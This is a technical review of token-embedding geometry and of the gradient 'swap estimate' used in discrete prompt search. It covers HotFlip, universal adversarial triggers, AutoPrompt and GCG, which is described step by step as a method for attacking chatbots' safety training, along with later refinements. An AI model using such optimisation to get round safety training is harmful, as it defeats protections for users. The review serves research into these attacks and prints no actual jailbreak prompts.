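This is good evidence that many odd tokens lie deep inside the cloud, though a token that never wins could also sit at the surface and win for only a very narrow range of directions. Not all interior tokens are odd. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary digits, letters and punctuation marks, 72 never won.

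The post used the result to explain why models cannot output certain tokens. This explanation is weaker for GPT-J than for GPT-2 because it relies on the same table both representing inputs and scoring outputs, and on each score being a plain dot product. GPT-J has separate input and output tables and adds a bias to each score.

### Do different models agree?

If the arrangement of tokens reflects language rather than chance, models trained separately should have similar arrangements. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, tested this within three families: four sizes of GPT-2, five of Llama 3 and three of Gemma 2. Models in a family have the same vocabulary, so each token in one has a counterpart in the others, even when their embeddings differ in dimension.

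Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every pair among the same 20,000 random tokens in each model, then correlated these values between models. A high correlation means that token pairs that are close in one model tend to be close in the other. Most correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, and nearly 1 between a Llama 3 model and its version trained to follow instructions. Correlations between Gemma 2 models were much lower, and the researchers could not explain why.

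The most important result for prompt search is that the larger Llama 3 models (8B, 11B and 70B), which have untied embeddings, matched the others only in the unembedding. Their input tables showed low correlations. A prompt search adjusts inputs, but for these models the evidence of a common arrangement comes only from the unembedding. Lee and colleagues also left this unexplained. One possible reason is that input rows move less from their random starting values in early training, as Lopardo and colleagues found in OLMo, so separately trained input tables may keep more of their unrelated starting positions.

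This correlation doesn't measure meaning, however, because nearly all of the roughly 200 million pairs formed by the 20,000 tokens are unrelated. Two tables could correlate strongly because the distances between unrelated tokens, such as "Nissan" and "although", are similar in both, even if the tokens closest to "Nissan" are different.

Lee and colleagues therefore also looked at small neighbourhoods. They took each token's 10 nearest neighbours and looked for the weighted average of them that came closest to the token itself:

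$$\min_{W} \Big\|e_i - \sum_{j \in N_i} W_{ij} e_j\Big\|^2, \qquad \sum_{j \in N_i} W_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of neighbour j. For example, a token halfway between two of its neighbours could have weights of 0.5 for each and 0 for the other eight. All tokens outside the set have a weight of 0, so two models can have similar weights only if their sets share many neighbours.

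Most tokens had similar weights in different models for Llama 3's unembeddings, and the paper reports the same trend for Llama 3's input embeddings and for Gemma 2. So the low overall correlation between Llama 3's input tables doesn't mean their small neighbourhoods are unrelated. Those neighbourhoods probably matter more for a search that moves between nearby tokens. A few tokens had a similarity of 0, and the researchers suspect these are under-trained and have more or less random embeddings.

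They also put the agreement between unembeddings to use by fitting a linear map from one model's space to another's on 100,000 pairs of unembeddings. They used this map to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 mostly had similar effects in the 8B version. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changes what a model does, but it concerns unembeddings rather than input embeddings.

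### Where the neighbours make sense

Some tokens have much more sensible neighbours than others. Lee and colleagues related this to the intrinsic dimension of a token's surroundings. They took the token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The intrinsic dimension is the number of these directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. For example, points along a straight line in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each point has three coordinates.

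For comparison, the researchers made the same measurement around random vectors. In GPT2-medium, these gave an average of 605, with a spread of 7.3. Here is a selection of the tokens they sampled:

| Intrinsic dimension | Token | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | 56 | 57, 58, 54, 55, 59 |
| 569 | But | Yet, However, nevertheless, theless, challeng |
| 577 | police | cops, Officers, RCMP, NYPD |
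| 599 | Nissan | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| 605 | (random vectors) | ranch, aval, neighb, Station |
| 613 | Pharma | Pharmaceutical, Medic, Drug, Doctors |
| 616 | Z | ze, zag, zig, zipper |
| 626 | acial | racial, acebook, ancial, mathemat |
| 635 | oit | Ire, mathemat, theless, FontSize |

Numbers and whole words have the most semantically coherent neighbours, and word fragments have the least. This agrees with the distributional theory, under which a fragment has no obvious token to end up near. The neighbours of "police" can fairly be called semantically coherent, but those of "acial" mostly have similar letters instead. "mathemat" and "theless" may also be hubs, since both appear near unrelated tokens.

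The random baseline doesn't separate the two kinds of token cleanly. "Pharma" lies above it with good neighbours, and "Nissan", whose neighbours are nearly all car makers, is less than one spread below it. The values also cover a narrow range. Points drawn from a random cloud with no structure have a value of 611, and even the value for "56" is only 17% lower. Lee and colleagues warn that only the relative values matter, because the absolute ones depend on the number of neighbours and the 95% threshold. The same tokens tended to have low values across models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not within Gemma 2.

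Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, estimated dimension differently, by counting the tokens within a distance r of a given token and tracking how the count grows with r. In a flat space of n dimensions, volume grows as $r^n$, so doubling the radius includes 4 times as many evenly spread points in a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The dimension is the slope of a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius.

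They applied this to GPT-2, to Mistral 7B and to Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. These are the median dimensions:

| Model | Full space | Tokens without digits | Tokens with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 498 | 15.8 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The last column is reliable only for GPT-2, because the two 7B models have only 44 and 31 tokens with digits. For GPT-2, it supports Lee and colleagues' finding that numbers form especially tight groups. Robinson and colleagues also found that most of GPT-2's other low-dimensional tokens were whole words, many related to dates and current events, and that fragments became more common as the dimension rose.

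At a dimension of 498, the radius around a token has to grow by a factor of only $100^{1/498}$, an increase of less than 1%, to take in a hundred times as many tokens. Around a typical number token in GPT-2, it has to grow by 34%. At 498 dimensions, many tokens are therefore almost equally near, and their ranking by distance depends on tiny differences. The estimate leaves out the very closest tokens, which may stand apart from the rest.

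The method assumes that tokens are spread evenly over whatever shape they form. If they aren't, a change in density can look like a change in dimension. Robinson and colleagues also noticed that the 100 or so tokens nearest to a Llemma token were all at the same distance from it, as were about 150 in Mistral. They suspected rounding in the stored numbers, but under-trained tokens could produce the same pattern. Land and Bartolo report that the Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies contain many single-byte tokens that no text can produce. If the input vectors of these tokens are all close to zero, they will all lie at nearly the same distance from any other token.

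### A space without a uniform shape

Robinson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the tokens lie on a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close and has the same dimension throughout any connected piece. The surface of a ball is a manifold, but a disc with a string attached isn't, because the dimension changes from 2 to 1 where they meet. In all three models, the dimension seemed to change abruptly between regions. They concluded that the tokens form a "stratified manifold", made of pieces with different dimensions, like the disc and string.

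They also found that the pieces have negative curvature, which means that the number of tokens grows faster with distance than it would in flat space. This estimate is much less certain than the dimension estimates. When they tried the method on a flat disc, whose curvature is 0, half of the curvature estimates fell outside the range from −65 to 117, while the dimension estimates were close to the true value of 2.

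A later paper, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), turned the argument about dimension into a statistical test. On a manifold, the slope of the counting curve should stay constant, so the test rejects the manifold hypothesis if the slope changes significantly (at the 0.001 level). The paper also tests a looser hypothesis, in which the slope may fall with distance but not rise, as it would for a rope, which is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away. In GPT-2, neither test found a violation around the token "#", where the dimension was about 53, but other tokens failed one or both tests.

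Robinson and colleagues argued that abrupt changes of this kind make a model's behaviour unstable, and that GPT-2 is bad at arithmetic because its number tokens are crowded together. They didn't measure either effect directly, and the three models differ in much more than geometry. The results are evidence against the idea that tokens lie on one smooth surface, where a prompt search could move smoothly from each token to the next.

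### Spelling, frequency and chance

The neighbours of "police" include "Police" and "cops". Only "cops" shows that the table groups tokens by meaning, since "Police" is the same word capitalised. A proper test would compare related tokens with unrelated ones of similar spelling and frequency. Lee and colleagues, like Rumbelow and Watkins before them, judged coherence by reading lists of neighbours, which are easy to over-interpret. One LessWrong user drew random vectors in GPT-2-large's embedding space and listed the ten tokens closest to each by cosine similarity. Most lists had no theme, but in perhaps a fifth, many of the tokens had something in common, such as being third-person singular verbs.

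Other patterns can appear without training. *Mapping the semantic void*, a LessWrong post from December 2023, reports that GPT-J's embeddings lie where two hollow spherical shells overlap. Dmitry Vaintrob commented that some of the post's observations probably follow from the high dimension alone and recommended repeating the measurements with random vectors. Vectors with 4,096 independent random entries lie in a thin shell because their lengths typically differ by only about 1%.

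Even a table with perfect semantic neighbourhoods would not settle how a search behaves. Take an untied model, multiply every input embedding by an invertible matrix A, and make the network begin by multiplying its input by the inverse of A:

$$e_i' = A e_i, \qquad f'(x) = f(A^{-1}x).$$

The two changes cancel, so every text prompt produces the same output and has the same loss. But if A stretches some directions more than others, the distances between tokens change, and their nearest neighbours can change too. An exhaustive search would therefore find the same best prompt in both models, but a search that rounds free vectors to the nearest token could end up with different prompts.

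## How little of the space legal tokens occupy, and what lies between them

Every vector has a nearest legal token embedding, so projection divides the whole space into cells, one per token. But the nearest token may be far away, and the model may treat a vector quite differently from the token it projects to. A short calculation gives the typical distance. Learning how a model treats the vectors between tokens requires feeding them in, as Matthew Watkins did with GPT-J in 2023 and 2024.

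### Caps on a sphere

If we ignore length and keep only direction, each token becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. The cap around a token contains every direction within an angle θ of it. In three dimensions, a cap with θ = 60° covers a quarter of the sphere, and six well-placed caps of that size cover all of it.

In more dimensions the caps shrink very quickly. The rim of a cap has radius sin θ. A half-sphere built on that rim would bulge out over the cap, so the cap has the smaller area of the two. The area of a sphere in d dimensions grows as its radius to the power d − 1, which gives

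$$\text{fraction covered by one cap} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(\sin\theta)^{d-1}.$$

For the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and sin 60° is 0.866, so one cap covers at most 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ of the sphere. Caps around all 50,257 tokens cover less than 10⁻⁴³ of it, even if none overlap. Sixty-degree caps are also generous, since they include every direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to some token.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest that GPT-2's tokens spread out in roughly 500 directions rather than 768. With d = 500, the caps still cover less than 10⁻²⁶ of the sphere. The bound stops being informative only below about 70 dimensions. Robinson and colleagues' estimates for Mistral and Llemma are far below 70, and on a sphere with so few dimensions the caps could overlap many times over. But those estimates describe the shape the tokens form, and nothing keeps a free vector on that shape when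 gradient descent adjusts all 4,096 of its numbers.

### The token nearest to a random direction

How far is a random direction from its nearest token? If the tokens are spread evenly, the cosine similarity between the random direction and any one token is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for d = 768. The chance that it exceeds some value t is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. The best match among V tokens lies near the value of t that about one token in V exceeds:

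$$V e^{-dt^2/2} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}} \approx 0.17.$$

A cosine similarity of 0.17 is an angle of about 80 degrees, so even the nearest token is almost at right angles to the random direction. (A more precise calculation gives 0.15, which puts the token slightly farther away.) With 500 dimensions, the similarity is 0.21, or 78 degrees. Adding tokens barely raises the similarity, because it depends on the vocabulary size V only through the logarithm of V. Doubling GPT-2's vocabulary would raise it from 0.168 to 0.173.

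Real embedding tables are not evenly spread. According to Watkins's *Mapping the semantic void*, GPT-J's embeddings have an average length of about 2, and their centroid lies 1.718 from the origin. The centroid of 50,257 independent random vectors of that length would lie only about 0.009 from the origin, so GPT-J's tokens cluster strongly around one direction. The average dot product between two embeddings equals the squared length of the centroid, 2.95. Dividing by 2 × 2 gives an average cosine similarity of about 0.74, which puts two typical tokens 42 degrees apart instead of 90.

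Crowding makes the caps overlap, which leaves even more of the sphere empty. It also makes a typical random direction less similar to its closest token. For GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a best cosine similarity of 0.07 with evenly spread tokens, but this much crowding lowers it to about 0.04. Clusters have a similar effect because they leave wider gaps elsewhere.

Distances from the centroid are more even. About 97% of GPT-J's tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from it, while around 1,000 are closer and 500 are farther. A random point at distance 1 from the centroid would be about 1.36 from the nearest ordinary token, so rounding it to the nearest token by Euclidean distance would almost certainly return one of the odd tokens near the centroid, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". These tokens act as hubs.

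The thin shell is not a finding about language, as Dmitry Vaintrob's point about random vectors suggested. A commenter, leogao, produced two similar shells from a single round cloud of random points centred away from the origin, and Watkins conceded in the comments on *Mapping the semantic void* that the shells need not be a result of training. Vaintrob did, however, find the large distance between the centroid and the origin unexpected.

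### Definitions for vectors that are not tokens

Watkins put a vector in place of a token's embedding in a prompt that began "A typical definition of" and recorded how GPT-J continued. He drew 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid.

GPT-J produced fluent definitions for vectors that correspond to no text. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of about 1 from the centroid, where the tokens are, most definitions were also about belonging to groups, and nearly all the rest were about power, states of being or the ability to do something. Animals appeared from about 1.2 and plants from about 2.4. Between roughly 2 and 200, many definitions described small objects, often round or with a hole in them. The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the shell of tokens. Beyond 500, they were mostly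 about groups again.

Watkins later drew 1,000 random points from the shell between 0.9 and 1.1. The theme of group membership accounted for 62.9% of the definitions, and three other vague themes brought the total to 93.7%. Only eight definitions fell outside the themes he had already catalogued. The definition of a random point among the tokens therefore gives very little indication of which token is nearest.

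The wording of the prompt affects the definitions. Watkins repeated the test with two other openings, using 50 vectors at each of 18 distances. When the prompt was "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions at distance 0.1 were "to be" or "to become", with no mention of groups. Farther out, the themes were much the same as before. So the definitions depend on distance from the centroid, but a region has no fixed meaning that appears with every prompt.

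### How far a token's definition reaches

Ordinary words behave differently from random points. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, from February 2024, Watkins took ten words that GPT-J could define, including "broccoli", "London" and "transistor". For each one he followed a straight line from the centroid through the token's embedding and out to a distance of 1,000. At each step he recorded the definition at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token. These are some of the results for "broccoli", slightly shortened:

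| Distance from centroid | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | a person who is not in a group |
| 0.51–0.53 | a member of the British royal family |
| 0.54–0.58 | a vegetable in the cabbage family |
| 0.90–1.00 (the token) | a vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 5.9–94 | a vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
| 129–145 | a small, green, edible vegetable |
| 187–250 | a person in a group with a common interest |

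For most of the ten words, a generic definition replaced the specific one at a distance between 0.49 and 0.64 on the inward path. On the outward path, the specific definition usually lasted past a distance of 100.

Watkins also moved in ten equal steps from each word to each of the others. The definition usually switched about halfway. Between "radio" and "laundry", for example, it described broadcasting up to the fifth step, a place to buy or sell things at the sixth, and a place for washing clothes at the seventh. Blends of the two words were rare, though the midpoint between "Laos" and "trumpet" produced a kind of trumpet in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

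In a third test, Watkins moved the ten words in random directions, using 100 random vectors at each of seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6. The definitions faded as the added vector grew, but traces of them remained even at 4.6. Watkins then repeated the test, rescaling each result to its original distance from the centroid. This time, almost nothing of a definition remained once the vector was more than 1 away from the token.

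It seems odd that a definition can survive a displacement of 4.6 in one version and disappear at 1 in the other. One simple rule fits both, along with the other two experiments. Write an embedding as

$$e = c + r,$$

where c is the centroid and r is the token's own part, with a length of about 1. Moving towards the centroid shrinks r, and the definition is lost when roughly half of it remains. Halfway between two unrelated tokens, the vector contains half of each token's r, and there the definition switches. A point on the shell at distance 1 from a token is 60 degrees away from it, as seen from the centroid, so it also keeps half of r. Random noise without rescaling leaves r whole, and the definition lasts much longer. The definition thus seems to survive while at least half of the token's own part remains alongside the centroid. Watkins did not test this rule, and it rests on ten words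 in one model.

If it holds, the region of the shell where GPT-J gives a token's own definition is about the size of a 60-degree cap. In 4,096 dimensions, caps of that size around every token together cover less than 10⁻²⁵¹ of the shell, so we would expect 1,000 random draws to turn up only generic definitions, as they did.

The rule also suggests how semantic coherence could help a search. If the r parts of two related tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5, their midpoint keeps 0.75 of each, measured along that token's own direction, so the line between them never enters the generic region. The line between two unrelated tokens just touches that region. Watkins's ten words were mostly unrelated, so his results can't confirm this.

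*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) blends the embeddings of two related words, "apples" and "bananas", in varying proportions and puts the result into prompts for Llama 3. The blend does not match any known token, yet Llama 3 treated it as a grammatical part of the sentence in prompts such as "Alice bought some … at the". In a yes-or-no prompt, the model's output moved smoothly from one answer to the other as the proportions changed.

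That smoothness is compatible with Watkins's sharp borders. Suppose the output can begin with only two possible words, and the difference between their logits falls steadily from 4 to −4 along the line. The probability of one word then falls gradually from 98% to 2%. At temperature zero, the output switches to the other word at the midpoint, and the rest of the definition depends on that first word. This is encouraging for prompt search because a loss computed from probabilities can change gradually even where the text changes abruptly.

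### Why the definitions turn generic

Several commenters suspected layer normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales its internal vectors to a standard size. Joseph Miller pointed out that this changes the geometry, because it in effect projects each vector onto a sphere. A comment on *Mapping the semantic void II* suggested a possible mechanism. To define a word, the model may have to mark the word's position by adding a small vector there. If the embedding is enormous, rescaling shrinks that added vector to almost nothing, and later layers can't detect which word to define. The commenter had not checked this, but it would explain why very long vectors get much the same definitions as very short ones.

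Watkins replied that GPT-J gives the same kind of answer when asked to define an empty pair of quotation marks, with no artificial vector involved. He argued in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (April 2024) that this rules out a central role for layer normalisation. That conclusion is too strong, because the empty quotation marks show only that GPT-J produces "a person who is a member of a group" when there is no word to define. Layer normalisation may still be the reason the network finds no usable word in a very long vector.

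The same post extended the tests to sixteen models, with 50 random vectors at each distance. Definitions about group membership were common in all the model families, and several models produced "a person who is not a member of the clergy". But distances are hard to compare between models. Mistral 7B's average token lies only 0.17 from the centroid, so a vector at distance 1 is far outside its shell of tokens but well inside GPT2-small's.

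One commenter attributed much of the strangeness to low temperature. Always choosing the most likely next word tends to produce long phrases of obvious continuations, where "a member of the" leads to "Church", and "Church of" leads to "England". Sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities should give a more representative set. This objection undermines Watkins's tentative proposal that the definitions map the model's concepts. It is less of a problem for the finding that ordinary words keep their definitions within a limited region, because the specific definitions also came from the low-temperature method.

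### Different behaviour around the same token

A vector can keep a token's definition but lose other information, such as its first letter. Watkins had earlier found 26 directions in GPT-J's embedding space, one for each letter, that identify a token's first letter with 98% accuracy. When the "broccoli" embedding was moved away from the B direction, GPT-J named a different first letter, such as R or O, but still defined the word correctly. Whether the displaced vector was equivalent to "broccoli" therefore depended on the prompt.

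Much smaller changes can matter in a well-chosen direction. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, studied Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as it learned six tasks one after another. They moved the embeddings of each input one step in the direction that raised the loss most, limiting the total size of the change to 0.1. In all six tasks, the token nearest to each altered vector by cosine similarity was still the original. The smallest margin between the original token and the next nearest was 0.07.

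This lookup measures only the embeddings, but Liu and colleagues also tested how much such changes hurt the model. With the tasks in a different order, perturbing the input embeddings along the gradient cut the average score from 53.2 to 32.3 out of 100. They ran the lookup only on single-step changes, so some tokens may have changed in this test. A model also trained on perturbed embeddings scored 39.6 under the same test. Its embedding table was frozen throughout, so the improvement came from the rest of the network. The distances between tokens therefore don't alone determine how sensitive a model is to movement around a token.

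Watkins, by contrast, found that random changes of size 0.1 left most definitions word for word the same. The models and tasks differ, but so does the direction of the change. For a small change δ, the loss changes by about g · δ, where g is the gradient. An optimiser looks for changes along the gradient, which have the largest effect for their size. A random change of the same size in d dimensions typically has only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of that effect, which is 64 times less for a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

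Vectors that round to the same token can therefore have very different losses. An optimiser can lower the loss substantially while its vector still rounds to the original token. Projection then returns that token with its original loss, so the search hasn't found a better prompt. This can happen even when tokens with similar meanings lie close together.

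## How a gradient estimates the effect of swapping a token

A prompt search can keep the prompt as actual tokens at every step, instead of moving vectors off their tokens and rounding them back. Such a search replaces one token at a time and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. The swap estimate is the change in loss predicted from the gradient for a replacement. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an influential search method from 2023, depends on this estimate, as did several earlier methods.

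### One backward pass for every swap

Let e be the embedding of the token at some position in the prompt, and let g be the gradient of the loss at e. A small move Δ changes the loss by about g · Δ. Replacing the token with one whose embedding is e′ is a move of e′ − e, so

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx g \cdot (e' - e).$$

Measuring the exact effect of every single-token replacement in a 20-token GPT-2 prompt would take 20 × 50,256 forward passes, or about a million. One backward pass gives g at all 20 positions, and each estimate then takes only a dot product of g with a row of the embedding table.

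Some papers write the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. Slightly raising entry v of the one-hot vector adds a little of token v's embedding to the input, so the slope for that entry is g · E[v]. A swap lowers the old token's entry from 1 to 0 and raises the new token's entry from 0 to 1, which again gives g · (e′ − e). This version makes it easier to see the estimate's weakness, which is that it assumes the slope stays constant between the two tokens, through mixtures of the two that no text can produce.

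The term g · e is the same for every candidate at a position, so a search needs it only when comparing swaps at different positions. Suppose the current token scores −3 at one position and the best alternative scores −2.8. At another position, the current token scores 0.5 and the best alternative −0.1. The first alternative has the lower score, but swapping it in would raise the estimated loss by 0.2, while swapping in the second would lower it by 0.6.

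### From changed letters to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to text attacks, targeting a classifier that read news stories letter by letter. It used the estimate to find the letters whose replacement would most increase the classifier's loss, so that the classifier would assign a story the wrong topic. Changing one letter of "mood" in a story about Soweto moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech".

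Most stories needed several changes, which Ebrahimi and colleagues found using beam search. This method keeps a small number of the best partly edited texts and extends each of them. They computed a new gradient after every change because the old one was for the previous version of the text. To produce training examples, they also used a faster method that computed one gradient and made all the top-ranked changes at once. This attack was weaker than beam search. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the text stays the same, so adding the estimates together ignores how the changes affect one another.

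In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues applied the estimate to whole vocabularies. They wanted one short sequence that would push a model towards the same prediction whatever text followed it, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts. At each position they took the k tokens with the best estimates, and they ran a beam search over the positions from left to right. They ranked the candidates by their actual loss on the batch, whereas HotFlip's beam search had ranked partial edits by adding up estimates. They also tried projected gradient descent, which moves the vectors freely and then maps them back to tokens, and found that the swap estimate converged faster.

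A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same technique to find out what a model has learned. It searched for prompts that would make BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks, give correct answers. The search takes one position at a time, shortlists k tokens by the swap estimate, runs the model on each and keeps the best. It tests the shortlisted tokens on different examples from those that supplied the gradient, so a token is less likely to win by suiting one batch. Shin and colleagues say that making a shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. The dot products take as many multiplications as the model needs to score the vocabulary for the next token.

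GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed to attack the safety training of chatbots, changes this procedure only slightly. As an optimisation method, it repeats four steps:

1. Score: compute the swap estimate for every token at every position that the search may change.
2. Shortlist: keep the k tokens with the lowest estimates at each position.
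3. Evaluate exactly: draw B swaps at random from the shortlists and compute the true loss of each resulting prompt.
4. Keep the best: make the swap with the lowest true loss.

AutoPrompt chooses a position first and does all its exact evaluations there, whereas GCG spreads them over all positions. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" but report that it greatly improved results for the same number of evaluations.

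A prompt of 20 GPT-2 tokens has about a million possible single-token swaps. With k = 100 and B = 200, GCG uses the gradient estimate to shortlist 2,000 of them, then draws 200 at random to test on the model. The estimate therefore rules out 99.8% of the swaps without a test. Its ranking within a position's shortlist doesn't matter, because every token there has the same chance of being drawn. GCG can work with a poor estimate as long as the shortlists contain some good swaps.

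In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) use this tolerance to skip the backward pass. They instead predict the gradient from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula. An error in the prediction can put the wrong tokens on a shortlist, but it can't make a bad swap look good in the exact evaluation.

As published, GCG makes the best swap in the batch even when that swap raises the loss. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses a version that keeps the current prompt when no candidate improves on it. When its experiments use a vocabulary of only two symbols, the search uses a shortlist of one, because a shortlist of two would contain the whole vocabulary and the gradient would have no influence.

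The estimate is also used outside attacks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (October 2026) measures how much each token of an answer contributes to the grade from a reward model. Replacing each of the N tokens in turn with a blank would take N forward passes, while the swap estimate needs a single backward pass. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) looks for swaps in a model's written reasoning that would make it less useful for training a copy. It chooses the best position and token together, so it has to keep the g · e term.

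*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that strongly activates chosen features inside a language model, states GCG's implicit assumption that the gradient value for a token is "predictive of the loss impact" of swapping that token in. Mathematical analysis can show when this assumption must hold, but not how often it holds in practice.

### How wrong the estimate can be

The estimate goes wrong because the gradient changes on the way from e to e′. Suppose that it changes at a rate of at most β, meaning that the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between them. The error then has a limit:

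$$\left|L(e') - L(e) - g \cdot (e' - e)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|e' - e\|^2.$$

*Convex Optimization* (2014) proves this in a few lines, and the proof also covers losses that are not convex (bowl-shaped). Imagine walking in a straight line from e to e′, a distance r. After a fraction t of the walk, the gradient differs from g by at most βtr, so the slope underfoot differs from the predicted slope by at most that much. Adding up these differences over the whole walk gives

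$$r\int_0^1 \beta t r \, dt = \frac{\beta}{2} r^2.$$

Going twice as far in the same direction doubles the predicted change but quadruples the possible error.

Here is an example in two dimensions. The current token lies at (0, 0), the gradient there is g = (−1, 0), and β is 2. Moving to the point (x, y) changes the loss by −x + x² + y². The search can choose between two tokens:

| | Near token | Far token |
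|---|---|---|
| Position | (0.4, 0.1) | (1.5, 1.0) |
| Predicted change in loss | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Squared distance | 0.17 | 3.25 |
| True change in loss | −0.23 | +1.75 |

The estimate ranks the far token first, even though it makes the prompt worse and the near token would have improved it. GCG would never test the near token with a shortlist of one, but with a shortlist of two it could evaluate both exactly and select the near token.

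In this example the errors are as large as the bound allows, because the loss curves upwards at the maximum rate in every direction. If it curved downwards at the same rate, the far token would lower the loss by 4.75. Given only g and β, the far token could change the loss by anywhere from −4.75 to +1.75, and the near token by anywhere from −0.57 to −0.23. The near swap is therefore certain to lower the loss, while the far swap could lower it much more or raise it.

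More generally, let c be the cosine similarity between the swap and the direction −g, in which the loss falls fastest. The bound guarantees an improvement if

$$\|e' - e\| < \frac{2c\,\|g\|}{\beta}.$$

Tokens with c close to 1 are easy to find in two dimensions but hard to find in thousands. If GPT-J's tokens were spread evenly around their centroid and the gradient pointed in a random direction, the best token would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with −g. Tokens in GPT-J lie about 1 from the centroid and about 1.4 from one another, so the best swap would have a predicted gain of about 0.07‖g‖ and a possible error of about β. The bound could guarantee an improvement only if ‖g‖ were more than 14 times β. Almost all of the swap is perpendicular to the gradient, which adds nothing to the predicted gain but still increases the possible error.

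This calculation is probably too pessimistic. The gradient is unlikely to point in a random direction relative to the tokens, since training shaped both the embedding table and the network that uses it. The bound also assumes that every swap goes in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. If the loss curves sharply in only a few of the 4,096 directions, most swaps will move mostly in other directions and have much smaller errors. The bound therefore explains why distance is a risk, but we can't use it to determine whether the estimate works on a real embedding table.

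One remedy is to take the slope at more than one point. In the example, the gradient at the far token is (2, 2), and its average with g is (0.5, 1). Using that average in place of g predicts a change of 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.75, which is exactly right. This works for any quadratic loss, like the one in the example, but it needs a backward pass at the candidate token, and doing that for every candidate would take more computation than testing them all. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a study of search engines that compare texts by their embeddings, uses a compromise that needs less computation. It averages the estimate over prompts in which random tokens replace some of the current ones, and reports that this is highly effective.

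### Direction and length

A dot product depends on both the direction of a move and its length. If θ is the angle between the swap and −g, the predicted decrease in loss is

$$-g \cdot (e' - e) = \|g\|\,\|e' - e\|\cos\theta.$$

A long move in a mediocre direction can therefore rank above a short move in an excellent one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAO-Attack* that GCG's ranking fails to separate direction from distance, which can lead to large, badly aimed swaps. In the example above, the near token has a cosine of 0.97 and a distance of 0.41, while the far token has a cosine of 0.83 and a distance of 1.80. The far token ranks higher because it is more than four times as far away.

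Xu and colleagues first keep the k tokens with the highest cosine, then sample from these, giving higher probability to tokens with a larger predicted decrease. With k = 1, this method would pick the near token in the example.

But a token in a good direction can still raise the loss if it is far away. For example, a third token at (3, 0.1) has a cosine of 0.999, so it would pass the first stage ahead of the other two. It would also score best in the second stage, with a predicted change of −3, yet its true change is +6.01. Xu and colleagues' analysis assumes a smooth loss and includes an error term that grows with the squared distance, but neither stage of the ranking subtracts that term. Methods that penalise distance address this error more directly.

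The preference for long moves also affects which tokens reach a search's shortlist. Each embedding is again the sum of the centroid c and the token's own part r. Every token has the same g · c, so only g · r affects the ranking. A token very near the centroid, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, has such a short r that its score is close to average whatever the gradient is, so it will hardly ever be shortlisted. Rounding, by contrast, favors such tokens because they are hubs.

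The token with the best swap estimate is the one that lies farthest in the direction −g. The LessWrong experiment with random directions selected tokens the same way, and it never selected 510 of GPT-J's tokens, including many ordinary characters. A search that always chose the token with the best estimate would be unlikely to try any of them, even where one of them would lower the loss most. A longer shortlist reduces this bias. In GPT2-xl, odd tokens such as "rawdownload" lie unusually far from the centroid, so ranking by the estimate could instead put them on too many shortlists.

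### Smoothness and semantic coherence

Neither the swap estimate nor its error bound includes any measure of meaning. The bound depends on the smoothness of the loss, which means that its gradient changes slowly from point to point. Smoothness is easy to confuse with semantic coherence, a property of the embedding table, because both seem to imply that nearby tokens are good candidates.

If the loss is smooth, the gradient gives good estimates for swaps between nearby tokens, whatever the tokens mean. At equal distances, the error bound is the same for replacing "police" with "cops" as for replacing "acial" with "acebook", two tokens that are similar only in spelling. If the embedding space is also semantically coherent, many nearby tokens behave alike, so replacing "police" with "cops" should usually change the model's predictions very little.

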